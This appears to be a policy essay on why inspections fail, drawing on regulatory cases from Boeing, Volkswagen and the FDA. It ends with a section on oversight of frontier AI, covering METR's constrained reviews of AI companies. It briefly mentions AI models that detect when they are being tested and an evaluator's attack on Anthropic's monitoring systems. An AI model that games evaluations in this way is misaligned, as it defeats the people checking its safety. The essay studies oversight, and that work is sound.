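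The FAA had also delegated part of the certification work to Boeing, under a programme that Congress had mandated. Boeing employees therefore carried out some of the regulator's duties while the company withheld crucial safety information, according to Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle*. Delegation can be justified because a manufacturer's engineers usually know an aircraft better than any official does, but it leaves fewer outsiders to discover what the manufacturer has left out. The aircraft still met the formal requirements, and Peter DeFazio, the committee's chairman, complained that it was "compliant and not safe", as Good Morning America reported.

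After the first crash, the FAA carried out a risk analysis that predicted further fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody corrected the problem. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and relied on an emergency directive to pilots to limit the risk. The directive did not mention MCAS. The second crash came before the new software was ready. This mistake differed from the one made at certification, because the FAA now had a warning and misjudged how long it could safely wait.

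Some of this looks more like capture than honest error. FAA managers overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

Crash investigators and the congressional committee established most of the facts, but only after people had died. Publishing the FAA's certification file beforehand might not have helped much, since readers would have lacked the same information the FAA did. Publishing the risk analysis made after the first crash could have helped more, because it predicted further crashes. An airline or a pilots' union could have understood that prediction without Boeing's design documents and asked why the aircraft was still flying.

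### Texas A&M: inspections that did not look for infections

In February 2006, a worker at Texas A&M University's high-containment laboratory fell ill after exposure to *Brucella*, a bacterium on the US government's list of potential bioweapons. In April, three other researchers tested positive for exposure to Q fever, which is on the same list. Federal law required the university to report both incidents immediately to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which regulates such research, but according to the Dallas Morning News (2007), it did not do so in either case.

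CDC inspectors who visited the laboratory during those years found that staff had not properly guarded lethal agents and infected animals, and that unauthorised employees had access to infectious diseases. But they did not find the infection. The infected worker was at home sick during the 2006 inspection, and nobody at the university mentioned it, according to Fierce Biotech's *CDC lab inspection process under scrutiny*.

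Most of the faults the inspectors found concerned security and access. A serious check of those could miss a sick employee, because the evidence was in medical tests and absence records. The inspectors also depended on the university to volunteer bad news, much as the FAA depended on Boeing. But they might have found out just by asking whether any staff had recently been ill, unless someone lied in reply.

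The Sunshine Project, a small group in Austin that campaigned against biological weapons, exposed the infections through the state's public-records law. The group wrote in *Bioweapons Infections Hit Texas A&M University Again* that it had been requesting documents since October 2006. It revealed the *Brucella* case in April 2007 and obtained the Q fever records on 25 June, after what it called a lengthy battle over freedom of information. The university reported the *Brucella* infection to the CDC only in April 2007, a year after confirming it.

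The CDC then moved quickly, ordering the laboratory on 30 June to stop all work on the listed agents and toxins. A CDC spokesman told CIDRAP News' *CDC suspends work at Texas A&M biodefense lab* that the agency had never issued such a broad suspension. Inspectors examined the laboratory again and found a long list of violations, according to CIDRAP News' *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007). Texas A&M later agreed to pay a $1 million fine. The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus* reports that the university's president, Elsa Murano, replied "Essentially, yes" when asked whether this meant that the university acknowledged the breaches.

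The same method also worked at the University of Texas at Austin, which had failed to report 10 of its 13 incidents over seven years, according to documents described in The Scientist's *Texas universities bombing biosafety?*. Two other campuses, where workers had been exposed to anthrax and tularemia, had reported the incidents as required.

Public information was decisive here, but nobody had published it willingly. The Sunshine Project needed a legal right to the records and the patience to spend months enforcing it. It also needed the laboratory to belong to a public university, because a private laboratory would not normally have had to answer a public-records request. The CDC still kept the list of suspended agents confidential for security reasons, but people could learn that the university had hidden infections without seeing that list.

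### Volkswagen: a test that the car could recognise

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) certifies that cars sold in the United States meet limits on air pollution. For years it approved Volkswagen diesels that met the limits only in the laboratory. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company had installed software that turned the pollution controls fully on only when it detected an emissions test. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

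Besides the initial certification, the EPA required manufacturers to test cars already in use, and it tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. Neither programme caught the problem. When software can recognise a test, a hundred passes provide little more evidence than one. Evaluators face a similar difficulty with AI models that can detect when they are being tested.

Researchers discovered Volkswagen's excess emissions partly by luck. In November 2012 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-governmental organisation, asked for bids to test diesel cars sold in America. It hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible, which suggests that it expected the cars to do well. West Virginia University's emissions research centre, CAFEE, took the job. Its researchers tested three vehicles in the laboratory, then measured their emissions over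 more than 1,500 miles of road per vehicle in California, according to a later presentation by CAFEE (2019). WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) reported that one Volkswagen exceeded the federal standard by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20.

The researchers had found that the cars polluted too much, but not why. A fault in the pollution controls could have produced the same readings. CAFEE submitted its final report in May 2014, and Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December. Volkswagen's engineers did not admit to Californian regulators that they had used a "defeat device" until 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report. CARB, the Californian regulator, credited the researchers in *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* with raising the questions that led to the discovery.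 The regulators also had power over Volkswagen that a university lacked. Every vehicle sold in the country needed a certificate from the EPA, and a vehicle with a defeat device could not have one.

The pollution standard was public and the cars were on public roads, so anyone with the right equipment could measure a car's emissions and compare them with the standard. The researchers did not need Volkswagen's cooperation, and the software did not detect a drive through California as a test. Volkswagen had not disclosed the software, and a more detailed report from the company would probably have contained the same false results.

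### Washington: warnings that nobody put together

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was approaching runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river. A helicopter flying that route over the eastern shoreline at the maximum altitude of 200 feet would pass only about 75 feet below a plane on a normal approach to the runway. The gap would be even smaller if the helicopter drifted west over the river.

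The FAA had approved the route and also ran the control tower, so it was largely checking its own work. It had plenty of evidence of the danger. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, reported in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) that airliners and helicopters near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024. In 85 of those encounters, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. These 85 are harder to dismiss than the full 15,214, many of which may have been harmless because pilots were often allowed to keep clear of other aircraft by sight. The data did not show when they were doing so.

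Between June 2022 and May 2025, an automated FAA system that picked out riskier encounters sent human reviewers 874 reports on the Washington area. The reviewers classified none of them as a near collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in the same period. The reviewers mainly asked whether anyone had broken a rule, but an encounter can be dangerous even when everyone follows the rules. They also didn't normally look at the voluntary reports that might have changed their minds.

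The FAA also had radar data that it used mostly to study efficiency. After the accident, analysts used it to identify 348 occasions since January 2018 when helicopters on two of the routes had come within 500 feet of planes using the airport. They also found that 260 of 523 recent flights on the northern part of Route 4 had exceeded the altitude limit at least once. Nobody at the FAA had used the data to track either problem.

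One familiar statistic would have led an analyst to conclude that Washington was safer than average. Cockpit systems that tell pilots to climb or descend to avoid a collision went off 13.9 times per 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally. That put Washington 114th out of 257 airports. However, the systems suppress these instructions below about 900 feet during a descent, to avoid false alarms, and the collision happened at about 278 feet.

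Some tower controllers had recognised the danger years earlier. After a near miss in 2013 between a military helicopter and a regional jet, a group of them proposed moving Route 4 away from the runway 33 approach. Members told investigators they had heard little back, although one recalled hearing that the route had to stay for reasons of security or continuity of government. The NTSB found no documents recording the request or an answer. In 2022 the group proposed marking three "hotspots" on the helicopter chart, one of them where the aircraft later collided. The FAA refused because the term applied to places on the ground. FAA rules also required an annual review of the routes, but the agency could not produce evidence of any.

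These failures were partly cultural. The NTSB presentation *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026) described a fear of retaliation for raising safety issues within the FAA's air traffic organisation. Better software would not have fixed managers' failure to respond to controllers.

The public could see only part of the evidence. A NASA reporting system publishes anonymised accounts from pilots and controllers, and a search found 33 close calls between planes and helicopters near the airport from 1988 to 2024. In the most recent, from April 2024, a pilot described passing over a helicopter about 300 feet below and asked for better separation. The FAA stopped adding entries to its own public database of near collisions in 2021 because of a software change. A reader of the NASA reports would have seen about one close call a year, while the FAA's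 internal systems recorded hundreds of close encounters a month.

Commercial tracking data might have filled some of the gap. But the Army and other armed services made 79% of helicopter flights on the nearby routes, and federal rules let military aircraft stop broadcasting their positions on sensitive missions.

The companies and units involved lacked information too. PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, did not have the FAA's data on close encounters and had not identified a heightened risk. Helicopter operators often did not know that their aircraft had set off alarms in other cockpits. When one operator found out during the investigation, it changed its procedures. The NTSB recommended that the FAA define close encounters objectively and publish a database of them. The definition matters because the count can be 85 alarming events or more than 15,000 mostly ambiguous ones, depending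 on the threshold.

### Five mechanisms of honest error

| Mechanism | Main example | Who brought the danger to light | Did public information help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken tools | Upper Big Branch | Agency staff found the bug after the explosion, and auditors found more | No; the published criteria did not match the program |
| Dependence on the inspected party | 737 MAX | Crash investigators and a congressional committee | Very little before the crashes |
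| Narrow search | Texas A&M | A campaign group | Yes, through a public-records law |
| Predictable tests | Volkswagen | University researchers | Yes; the cars and the standard were open to outsiders |
| Data nobody analysed | Washington | Controllers beforehand, the NTSB afterwards | Only fragments were public, and they led to no action |

These mechanisms overlap. The CDC both depended on Texas A&M and searched too narrowly, and MSHA also left dust samples untested for three weeks. The five failures were picked to illustrate different problems, so they cannot show which mechanism is most common.

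These cases suggest why adding inspectors can fail to catch more dangers. A second official running MSHA's program would have received the same faulty list, and a second laboratory repeating the standard emissions test would have passed the same Volkswagens. These are common-cause failures, in which the same flaw defeats every check of the same kind, so adding a different kind of check is more useful than repeating the first. CAFEE's road test was useful because it worked differently from the laboratory test, even though the EPA had far more authority and tested far more cars.

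Publication would have let analysts outside the FAA count close encounters and let programmers check MSHA's code against its criteria. It helps much less in a case like Boeing's, where someone has to get the missing fact another way, perhaps from an employee or by testing the product.

In the two cases where outsiders succeeded, the Sunshine Project demanded internal records and CAFEE took its own measurements. Neither relied on a safety report that the company or university had chosen to publish. Neither method carries over fully to frontier AI. A group that tried the Sunshine Project's method in California would run into the public-records exemption for incident reports. Outsiders can run their own tests on a model that a company has released, but not on one that it uses only internally.

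The outsiders also needed a regulator, because the Sunshine Project could not shut a laboratory and CAFEE could not refuse to certify a car. Once they had shown the CDC and the EPA where to look, those agencies could use their existing powers.

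## How are inspectors corrupted or captured?

An outsider who discovers a danger still depends on an agency to act, and companies have several ways to make the agency less willing. They can bribe its inspectors, offer them jobs or befriend them. Where the inspectors are private auditors, the companies often choose and pay them. Bribery is a crime, but much of the rest can be legal. All of these can lead to capture, in which inspectors come to favour the interests of the industry they inspect.

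### Bribery: the approval of generic drugs

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a generic drug in the United States needed approval from a small division of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Early approval was worth a lot of money. Mylan, a manufacturer, estimated that it lost $10 million in sales by coming late to the market with ibuprofen. Even a company with a good drug could therefore profit from a corrupt reviewer who moved its application forward or held a rival's back.

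Charles Chang, a supervisory chemist, could do both. He told Congress that he had sometimes helped smaller companies by giving their applications to faster reviewers. Mylan described the opposite treatment at a hearing in May 1989, reported in Citeline's *Mylan Diazepam Approval Was Delayed by FDA*. Its application for the drug clonidine was nearly ready for approval when the division gave it to a second reviewer, who started again. She recommended approval, but Chang let the application sit for two months and then gave it to a third reviewer, who also started again. Mylan applied in November 1984 and got approval in June 1987. American Therapeutics, which prosecutors accused of bribing Chang, had received approval for the same drug in May 1986.

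Mylan complained to the division's director, who, by the company's account, refused to intervene and became increasingly hostile. Mylan also hired private detectives, whose photographs and documents suggested that drug companies were giving Chang valuable gifts. In June 1988 Mylan took this evidence to a House subcommittee chaired by John Dingell, which referred the criminal allegations to the health department's inspector general. Chang pleaded guilty and resigned. By July 1992, eight companies and 29 people, including five FDA employees, had either admitted fraud or corruption or lost in court, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Follow-Up Review of the Food and Drug Administration's Generic Drug Approval Process*.

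Dingell said in July 1989 that seven of the division's 30 chemists and consumer information officers had received illegal gratuities or accepted offers of them, according to the Pink Sheet's *Generic Drug Probe Includes Two More FDAers Being Investigated by US Attorney*. That is nearly one in four, whereas the earlier calculation of false clearances assumed that one inspector in 20 was corrupt. But the division is not a fair sample of regulators, because investigators examined it in response to allegations.

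Companies that complained feared retaliation from the division. Mylan said an FDA employee had told it that it would never get approvals for its plant in Puerto Rico. An FDA inspector turned up at the main factory of another manufacturer, Barr Laboratories, on the day it testified against the agency. The timing may have been a coincidence, but Dingell said the fear of retaliation rested on "a realistic reading of the situation at FDA". An inspected company is often the first to notice that an inspector is corrupt, but it has a lot to lose by reporting it.

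The harm to patients seems to have been smaller than the scale of the bribery might suggest. The FDA's commissioner, Frank Young, said that at least seven of the 20 largest generic-drug companies showed signs of fraud or serious manufacturing flaws. But the agency tested the 30 leading generic drugs, which made up 76% of the market, and found them safe, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report on Generic Drug Firms Finds Fraud but No 'Poison Pills'*. The agency had an obvious interest in that result, but the result is consistent with the companies having paid mostly for speed.

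### Leaks and job offers: KPMG

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board inspects the firms that audit American public companies. It chooses a sample of each firm's audits and keeps the list secret until it notifies the firm. In its 2013 inspections, it found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined, and KPMG made improving its inspection results a priority.

In 2015 KPMG hired Brian Sweet, who had helped inspect its audits for the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order whose facts KPMG admitted, Sweet copied the Board's list of the KPMG audits it planned to inspect that year, and its criteria for choosing them, before he left. On his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him over lunch about the Board's plans. Sweet testified that a senior partner told him the next day to remember where his paycheck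 came from.

The 2015 list helped KPMG only a little, because the firm had already locked the files on all but two of the audits under its own policy. The firm could still coach partners on how to answer the inspectors. After obtaining the 2016 list, KPMG staff reviewed some of the selected audits again and revised the working papers, although the firm had already issued its audit reports. The firm's inspection results improved substantially.

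Anyone who relied on those results would have concluded that KPMG's audits had improved. The inspectors who examined the papers may have been honest and competent, but a leak had made their sample unrepresentative. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory tests for much the same reason. In 2017 KPMG obtained the list again, but others at the firm found out and reported it before anyone could change the papers.

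The later leaks came from people still at the Board. Cynthia Holder, an inspections leader, passed information to Sweet and then joined KPMG herself, according to International Tax Review's *KPMG US settles PCAOB case for $50 million*. Prosecutors said that another inspections leader, Jeffrey Wada, leaked plans in the hope of a job offer, according to Going Concern's *Turns Out the Secret PCAOB Inspection List Isn't Intangible Property*. A job is a convenient reward for a favour because the salary is legal and arrives later, and the company can usually cite the inspector's real expertise as its reason for hiring.

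A jury convicted Wada and David Middendorf, a senior KPMG partner, of fraud, but the cases later collapsed. After a ruling in an unrelated case, prosecutors conceded that the Board's confidential plans were not "property" under the fraud law, and in December 2023 an appeals court sent the cases back for dismissal, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* reports that courts also threw out the convictions of Holder and of three people who had pleaded guilty, including Sweet. A legislature that wants to keep an AI regulator's test plans secret would do better to make leaking them a specific offence than to rely on general fraud law.

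### Closeness to industry: oil in Louisiana and nuclear power in Japan

Some inspectors need no reward for a particular favour because they already share much of the industry's outlook. In October 2008 an anonymous letter to federal prosecutors in New Orleans alleged that some employees of the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling in the United States, had accepted hunting and fishing trips from an oil and gas company. The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's resulting report, *Island Operating Company, et. al* (2010), came out in May, a month after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico.

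Several employees at the agency's office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, admitted taking gifts such as trips to sporting events, according to Government Executive's *MMS employees in Louisiana admit accepting gifts from oil and gas companies* (2010). Emails showed that companies had also invited staff to skeet-shooting contests. Straub (2010) reported for the news service Greenwire that some officials considered themselves part of the industry. Mary Kendall, the acting inspector general, said she was most concerned about the environment in which the inspectors worked.

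The report is better evidence about that office than about the disaster. Kendall wrote that all the conduct occurred before 2007, more than three years before the explosion. The Department of the Interior's press release, *Salazar* (2010), gave a longer period, 2000 to 2008, and announced that Interior Secretary Ken Salazar had asked her to find out whether violations had continued after new ethics rules in 2009. A few football tickets also seem unlikely to explain a drilling accident. They may matter more as a sign of how close the inspectors were to the people they inspected.

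Investigators in Japan found that a nuclear regulator had been captured, and their explanation did not depend on gifts. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, Japan's parliament, the National Diet, appointed a ten-member commission, which held 900 hours of hearings. It published its conclusions in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the commission used the term "regulatory capture" to describe the relationship between the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, which regulated the plant, and the plant's operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The agency belonged to the ministry that also promoted nuclear power.

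The commission called the accident "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. But in a passage quoted in beSpacific's *Report*, it traced the root causes to organisations and rules that supported bad decisions, rather than to any individual's competence. "Collusion" is a strong word for a failure that the commission did not trace to individuals, and hindsight makes it easier to see which warnings mattered. If the diagnosis is right, though, investigators looking for bribes would have found little wrong with the regulator, and replacing its staff would probably have put new officials in the same position.

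### Payment by the inspected: pollution audits in Gujarat

These cases came to light because something went wrong or somebody complained. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) instead measures dishonesty across a whole system of audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, then describes an experiment to reduce it.

From 1996, the more polluting factories in Gujarat had to have an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, sampled the air and water, and reported to the state pollution board. Plants and auditors told the researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, or about $200 to $300. Taking and analysing the samples would have cost much more than that, so some auditors were presumably making up the numbers.

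The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a reformed system for two years. To learn the true pollution levels, they sent technical staff from engineering colleges to repeat the auditors' measurements at the same places. These back-checks were unannounced and usually took place within a couple of weeks of the audit.

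| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Back-checks that auditors knew about | None | 20% of readings |
| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | About 29% | About 5% |
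| Readings for airborne particles that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| The same, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Auditors in the ordinary system placed most of their readings for airborne particles between 75% and 100% of the limit, low enough to pass without looking suspiciously clean. Carelessness alone doesn't explain this pattern, because careless errors would have scattered the readings in both directions. The auditors reported 7% of these readings as over the limit, while back-checks put 59% over it. The bunching was weaker across all pollutants combined, but audit readings were still 27 percentage points more likely than back-checks to fall in that 75% to 100% range.

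In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants in the reformed system. The improvement therefore did not depend on finding more honest auditors. This is some of the best evidence available that auditors' honesty depends on who hires, pays and checks them.

The plants also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the reformed group than at those in the ordinary group. Most of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear because the board reserved its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which was too little to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary group also accounted for part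 of the average difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces the difference to 0.11 standard deviations, although the researchers had evidence that those readings were genuine.

Accurate reports could change the plants' behaviour because the board had the power to penalise them. In the year before the experiment, about a tenth of the plants had lost their water or electricity supply at least once as a penalty. The same reform might achieve little for AI if the regulator could not act on honest reports.

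### Davis-Besse: favour or error?

The researchers in Gujarat could repeat a measurement and see that an auditor had lied. Nobody can check a judgement about an uncertain risk this way, so favouritism is much harder to prove. For example, three official bodies argued over one decision about the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio and never settled the motive.

In 2001 operators found cracks in the nozzles that pass through the lid of a reactor in South Carolina. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked similar plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. An inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant, wanted to wait until its planned refuelling at the end of March 2002. The NRC's staff drafted an order to close the plant and sent it to the commissioners on 21 November. About a week later the staff accepted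 a compromise in which FirstEnergy would shut the plant down by 16 February and take extra precautions until then.

After the shutdown, FirstEnergy found that leaking boric acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole in the reactor's six-inch-thick steel lid. Only a thin, bulging steel lining still held in the cooling water. If it had burst and the back-up systems had failed, the core would probably have melted.

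The NRC's inspector general concluded in December 2002 that the delay was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on the company. He also found that the agency seemed to demand absolute proof of danger before it would close a plant. The NRC's chairman replied nine days later in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the staff had unanimously agreed that running until February posed no significant safety concern. The agency's request to the plants had always allowed a later date if the owner could justify it. The cracks in the nozzles turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted, and the staff had not known about the hole.

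Meserve was right that the hole is not evidence of what the officials intended, because they were deciding about cracks. His argument that the cracks matched the prediction is weaker, because a risk can be too high even if the accident does not happen. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that the NRC's estimate of the risk was flawed and too low, and that even this estimate exceeded the level the agency generally accepted.

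GAO also found little evidence that the extra precautions had resolved the staff's safety concerns. In September the staff had concluded that the plant met only one of five safety principles, and the NRC had no record of how the compromise fixed the other four. One NRC official called the precautions "window dressing". The staff thought the most useful one was an operator whose only job would be to turn on emergency equipment if needed, but they learned after approving the plan that this operator would have other duties. The NRC took a year to explain its decision in writing. GAO found nothing in the NRC's records that could confirm or refute its denial of a financial motive. The NRC (2004) objected that a draft of GAO's report was unbalanced.

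Even a full record might not have shown whether an official who gave the company's costs slightly too much weight had been captured or was trying to follow policy. Reducing "unnecessary regulatory burden" was one of the NRC's official goals, so an honest official was supposed to consider the cost of a shutdown. None of the inspector general's five findings alleged a bribe.

There was also plenty of honest error. NRC inspectors at the plant knew about the boric acid deposits but did not realise what they meant. The agency also inspected FirstEnergy less because it regarded the company as a good performer. An NRC official told a meeting that plant workers had needed crowbars to break deposits off the lid, the Ohio broadcaster Ideastream (2002) reported. David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety expert, complained that the company had not reported earlier signs of corrosion. An official who is not told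 about such signs can make a very bad decision without favouring anyone.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

Back-checks have the strongest support, although Duflo and colleagues tested them only as part of a package. When the bonus for accuracy began in the second year, the pollution reported by auditors in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations. Auditors who had recently been back-checked also became more accurate in their ordinary audits. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are only suggestive. The researchers argued that the parts of the package depended on each other. For example, if plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency.

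A regulator could back-check evaluations of AI companies by having a second team repeat a random sample of an evaluator's tests. This would suit tests with a measurable result, such as how often a model helps with a dangerous request. It would be much less useful for deciding whether a whole safety case is good enough, which is closer to the judgement at Davis-Besse. The second team also needs to be independent. In Gujarat, the back-checkers came from colleges that were never allowed to audit the plants in the study, so they had no clients there to please.

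**Rotation** looks weak on its own. Gujarat's ordinary system barred an audit firm from examining the same plant for more than three years in a row, and auditors still lied. A new auditor whom the plant has chosen and paid has much the same incentives as the old one, though Tirole may still be right that long relationships make hidden payments easier. Without a comparison group that lacked the limit, nobody can say whether it helped.

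Random assignment goes further, because neither the company nor a manager at the regulator can choose a friendly inspector. It was part of the package of reforms that worked in Gujarat. The health department's inspector general recommended it for generic drugs in 1989, and Chang himself suggested a lottery in an affidavit, as the Pink Sheet reported. But in 1991 the FDA's managers were still choosing reviewers. Contrary to the agency's own policy, they gave one reviewer all five applications for the drug ketoprofen that had arrived on the same day from competing companies. The managers said they considered a reviewer's expertise, which is reasonable. For AI, a regulator might have to draw lots among the few people who understand a particular kind of test.

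**Higher pay** seems to work only with supervision. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. In Gujarat the reformed system paid nearly twice the usual fee, but audit firms that worked under both systems kept reporting less pollution in their ordinary audits, so the extra income alone had not made them honest. Still, a fee too low to pay for the tests encourages auditors to invent results.

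**Inspectors general** have a mixed record in these cases. They documented the gifts in Louisiana and helped to convict the drug reviewers, but an anonymous letter started the first investigation and Mylan's detectives started the second. They could recommend changes but not impose them. Three years after the 1989 report, the HHS Office of Inspector General was still pressing the FDA to adopt some of the same reforms, even though the White House budget office had by then taken generic-drug approval off its list of high-risk programmes. These cases cannot show whether agencies with an inspector general are less corrupt than agencies without one. An inspector general is also part of the government, and so is a weaker defence against pressure from a president than against pressure from a company.

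Nobody tested the **publication of findings** in any of these cases, so the argument for it rests on what readers might have noticed. Publishing full inspection reports would not have exposed KPMG's doctored papers, because the Board already published parts of the reports and the complete versions would have contained the same flattering results. Publishing the scientific data on generic drugs would not have exposed Chang either, because the data could be sound while the order of approval was corrupt. A public log of when each application arrived and when the FDA acted on it might have exposed him, and Mylan could have used it to see unequal treatment without hiring detectives. For example, the inspector general's auditors found an application that had waited 599 days for a first decision, while another company that applied later got one after 169 days.

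When the NRC decided in December 2001 to let the Davis-Besse reactor run for more than two more months, the most useful document it could have published was an explanation of that decision. Outside engineers could then have asked how a plant that failed four safety principles in September had become safe enough by the end of November. The NRC might have had a good answer, and writing the explanation would have forced it to find out whether it did. An agency can publish its reasons and still keep its inspection plans secret until the inspection is over, as the KPMG case suggests it should.

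## Why might an honest inspector misjudge frontier AI?

The officials who let Davis-Besse keep running could draw on decades of experience with reactors, but inspectors of frontier AI have few settled methods, and the company they are examining owns much of the evidence.

Some of the fullest first-hand accounts of this work come from METR, the non-profit whose employee attacked Anthropic's monitoring systems. METR is not a regulator and cannot block a release, but it saw a good deal of non-public evidence at the leading companies in 2026 and has been fairly open about what the companies would not let it ask or publish.

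### Questions that needed a reason

In May 2026 METR published its Frontier Risk Report on the risk of people losing control of AI systems. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta took part. Ajeya Cotra, who ran the process for METR, described it that July on her blog, Planned Obsolescence.

METR had to show in advance that each piece of information it hoped to publish was closely related to misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The team therefore had to plan its argument about risk before seeing the evidence, then write questions to fill in each part of it. It could ask whether a company's models reasoned in "neuralese", an internal code that people cannot read, rather than in English, and all four companies said that theirs did not. But it could not ask a company to describe its training process in detail, because the link between such an open-ended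 question and misalignment would not have been immediately obvious.

The companies' answers arrived slowly and in formal language because METR's contacts passed them to superiors, and lawyers and communications staff reviewed them. The companies could also redact anything they had supplied, so for months only a very small group inside METR could see and discuss all the evidence. When the group could finally talk to other experts, those experts raised many considerations that were new to it. In the earlier exercise at Anthropic, only one METR employee had this access, and he spent three weeks hiding his reactions in meetings with his own manager.

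A friend of Cotra's compared the process to checking a building's security without the blueprints, by asking the owner, "Are you aware of any doors that might be unlocked?" The owner can truthfully say no even if a door is unlocked. Lawyers who review an answer have good reason to remove false statements, but they may also remove a stray remark that would have prompted a follow-up question. Under METR's terms, the inspectors at Texas A&M would have had to explain why sick leave was relevant before they could ask about it.

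Cotra is a credible source on these constraints because her own team did the work, though METR also stands to gain from wider access. She does not name a danger that the process missed, but that would be hard to do, since her complaint is about things nobody thought to look for.

### What a second reader caught

METR has also reviewed risk reports that Anthropic writes about its own models. In this role, it checks an argument that the company has already made.

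In a February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR (2026) found that the report's evidence did not adequately support this claim. Anthropic had cited a survey of how its staff used the model, but METR thought the sample was too small and the answer options too coarse to reveal much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

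METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Someone who checked only the conclusion would have found nothing wrong. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI might greatly accelerate AI research before it could fully automate that research.

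Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company crosses it if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It also admitted that it was less sure than before, because its most concrete tests were no longer registering improvements (Benzinga, 2026).

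*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, which METR had, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the overall acceleration could plausibly have exceeded two. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

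METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but added that those models might plausibly have crossed the threshold already. The public wording was compatible with the private estimate, and METR did not accuse anyone of lying. An honest official who read only the public version would still have believed that the threshold was further off than it was.

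METR published this correction on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date of the models it concerned. If Anthropic was improving its models at twice the old pace, it made as much progress in those weeks as it would previously have made in more than seven months. Cotra notes that earlier that week Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

### What other readers still cannot check

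METR published a larger study on the same day, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Brinsa notes that the team was not unanimous.

Outsiders can dispute part of METR's assessment because METR described its analysis of an index that combines many benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. The main estimate was a 1.9-fold speed-up, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR said this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models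 are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. A statistician independent of METR and Anthropic could try to work out which explanation is right.

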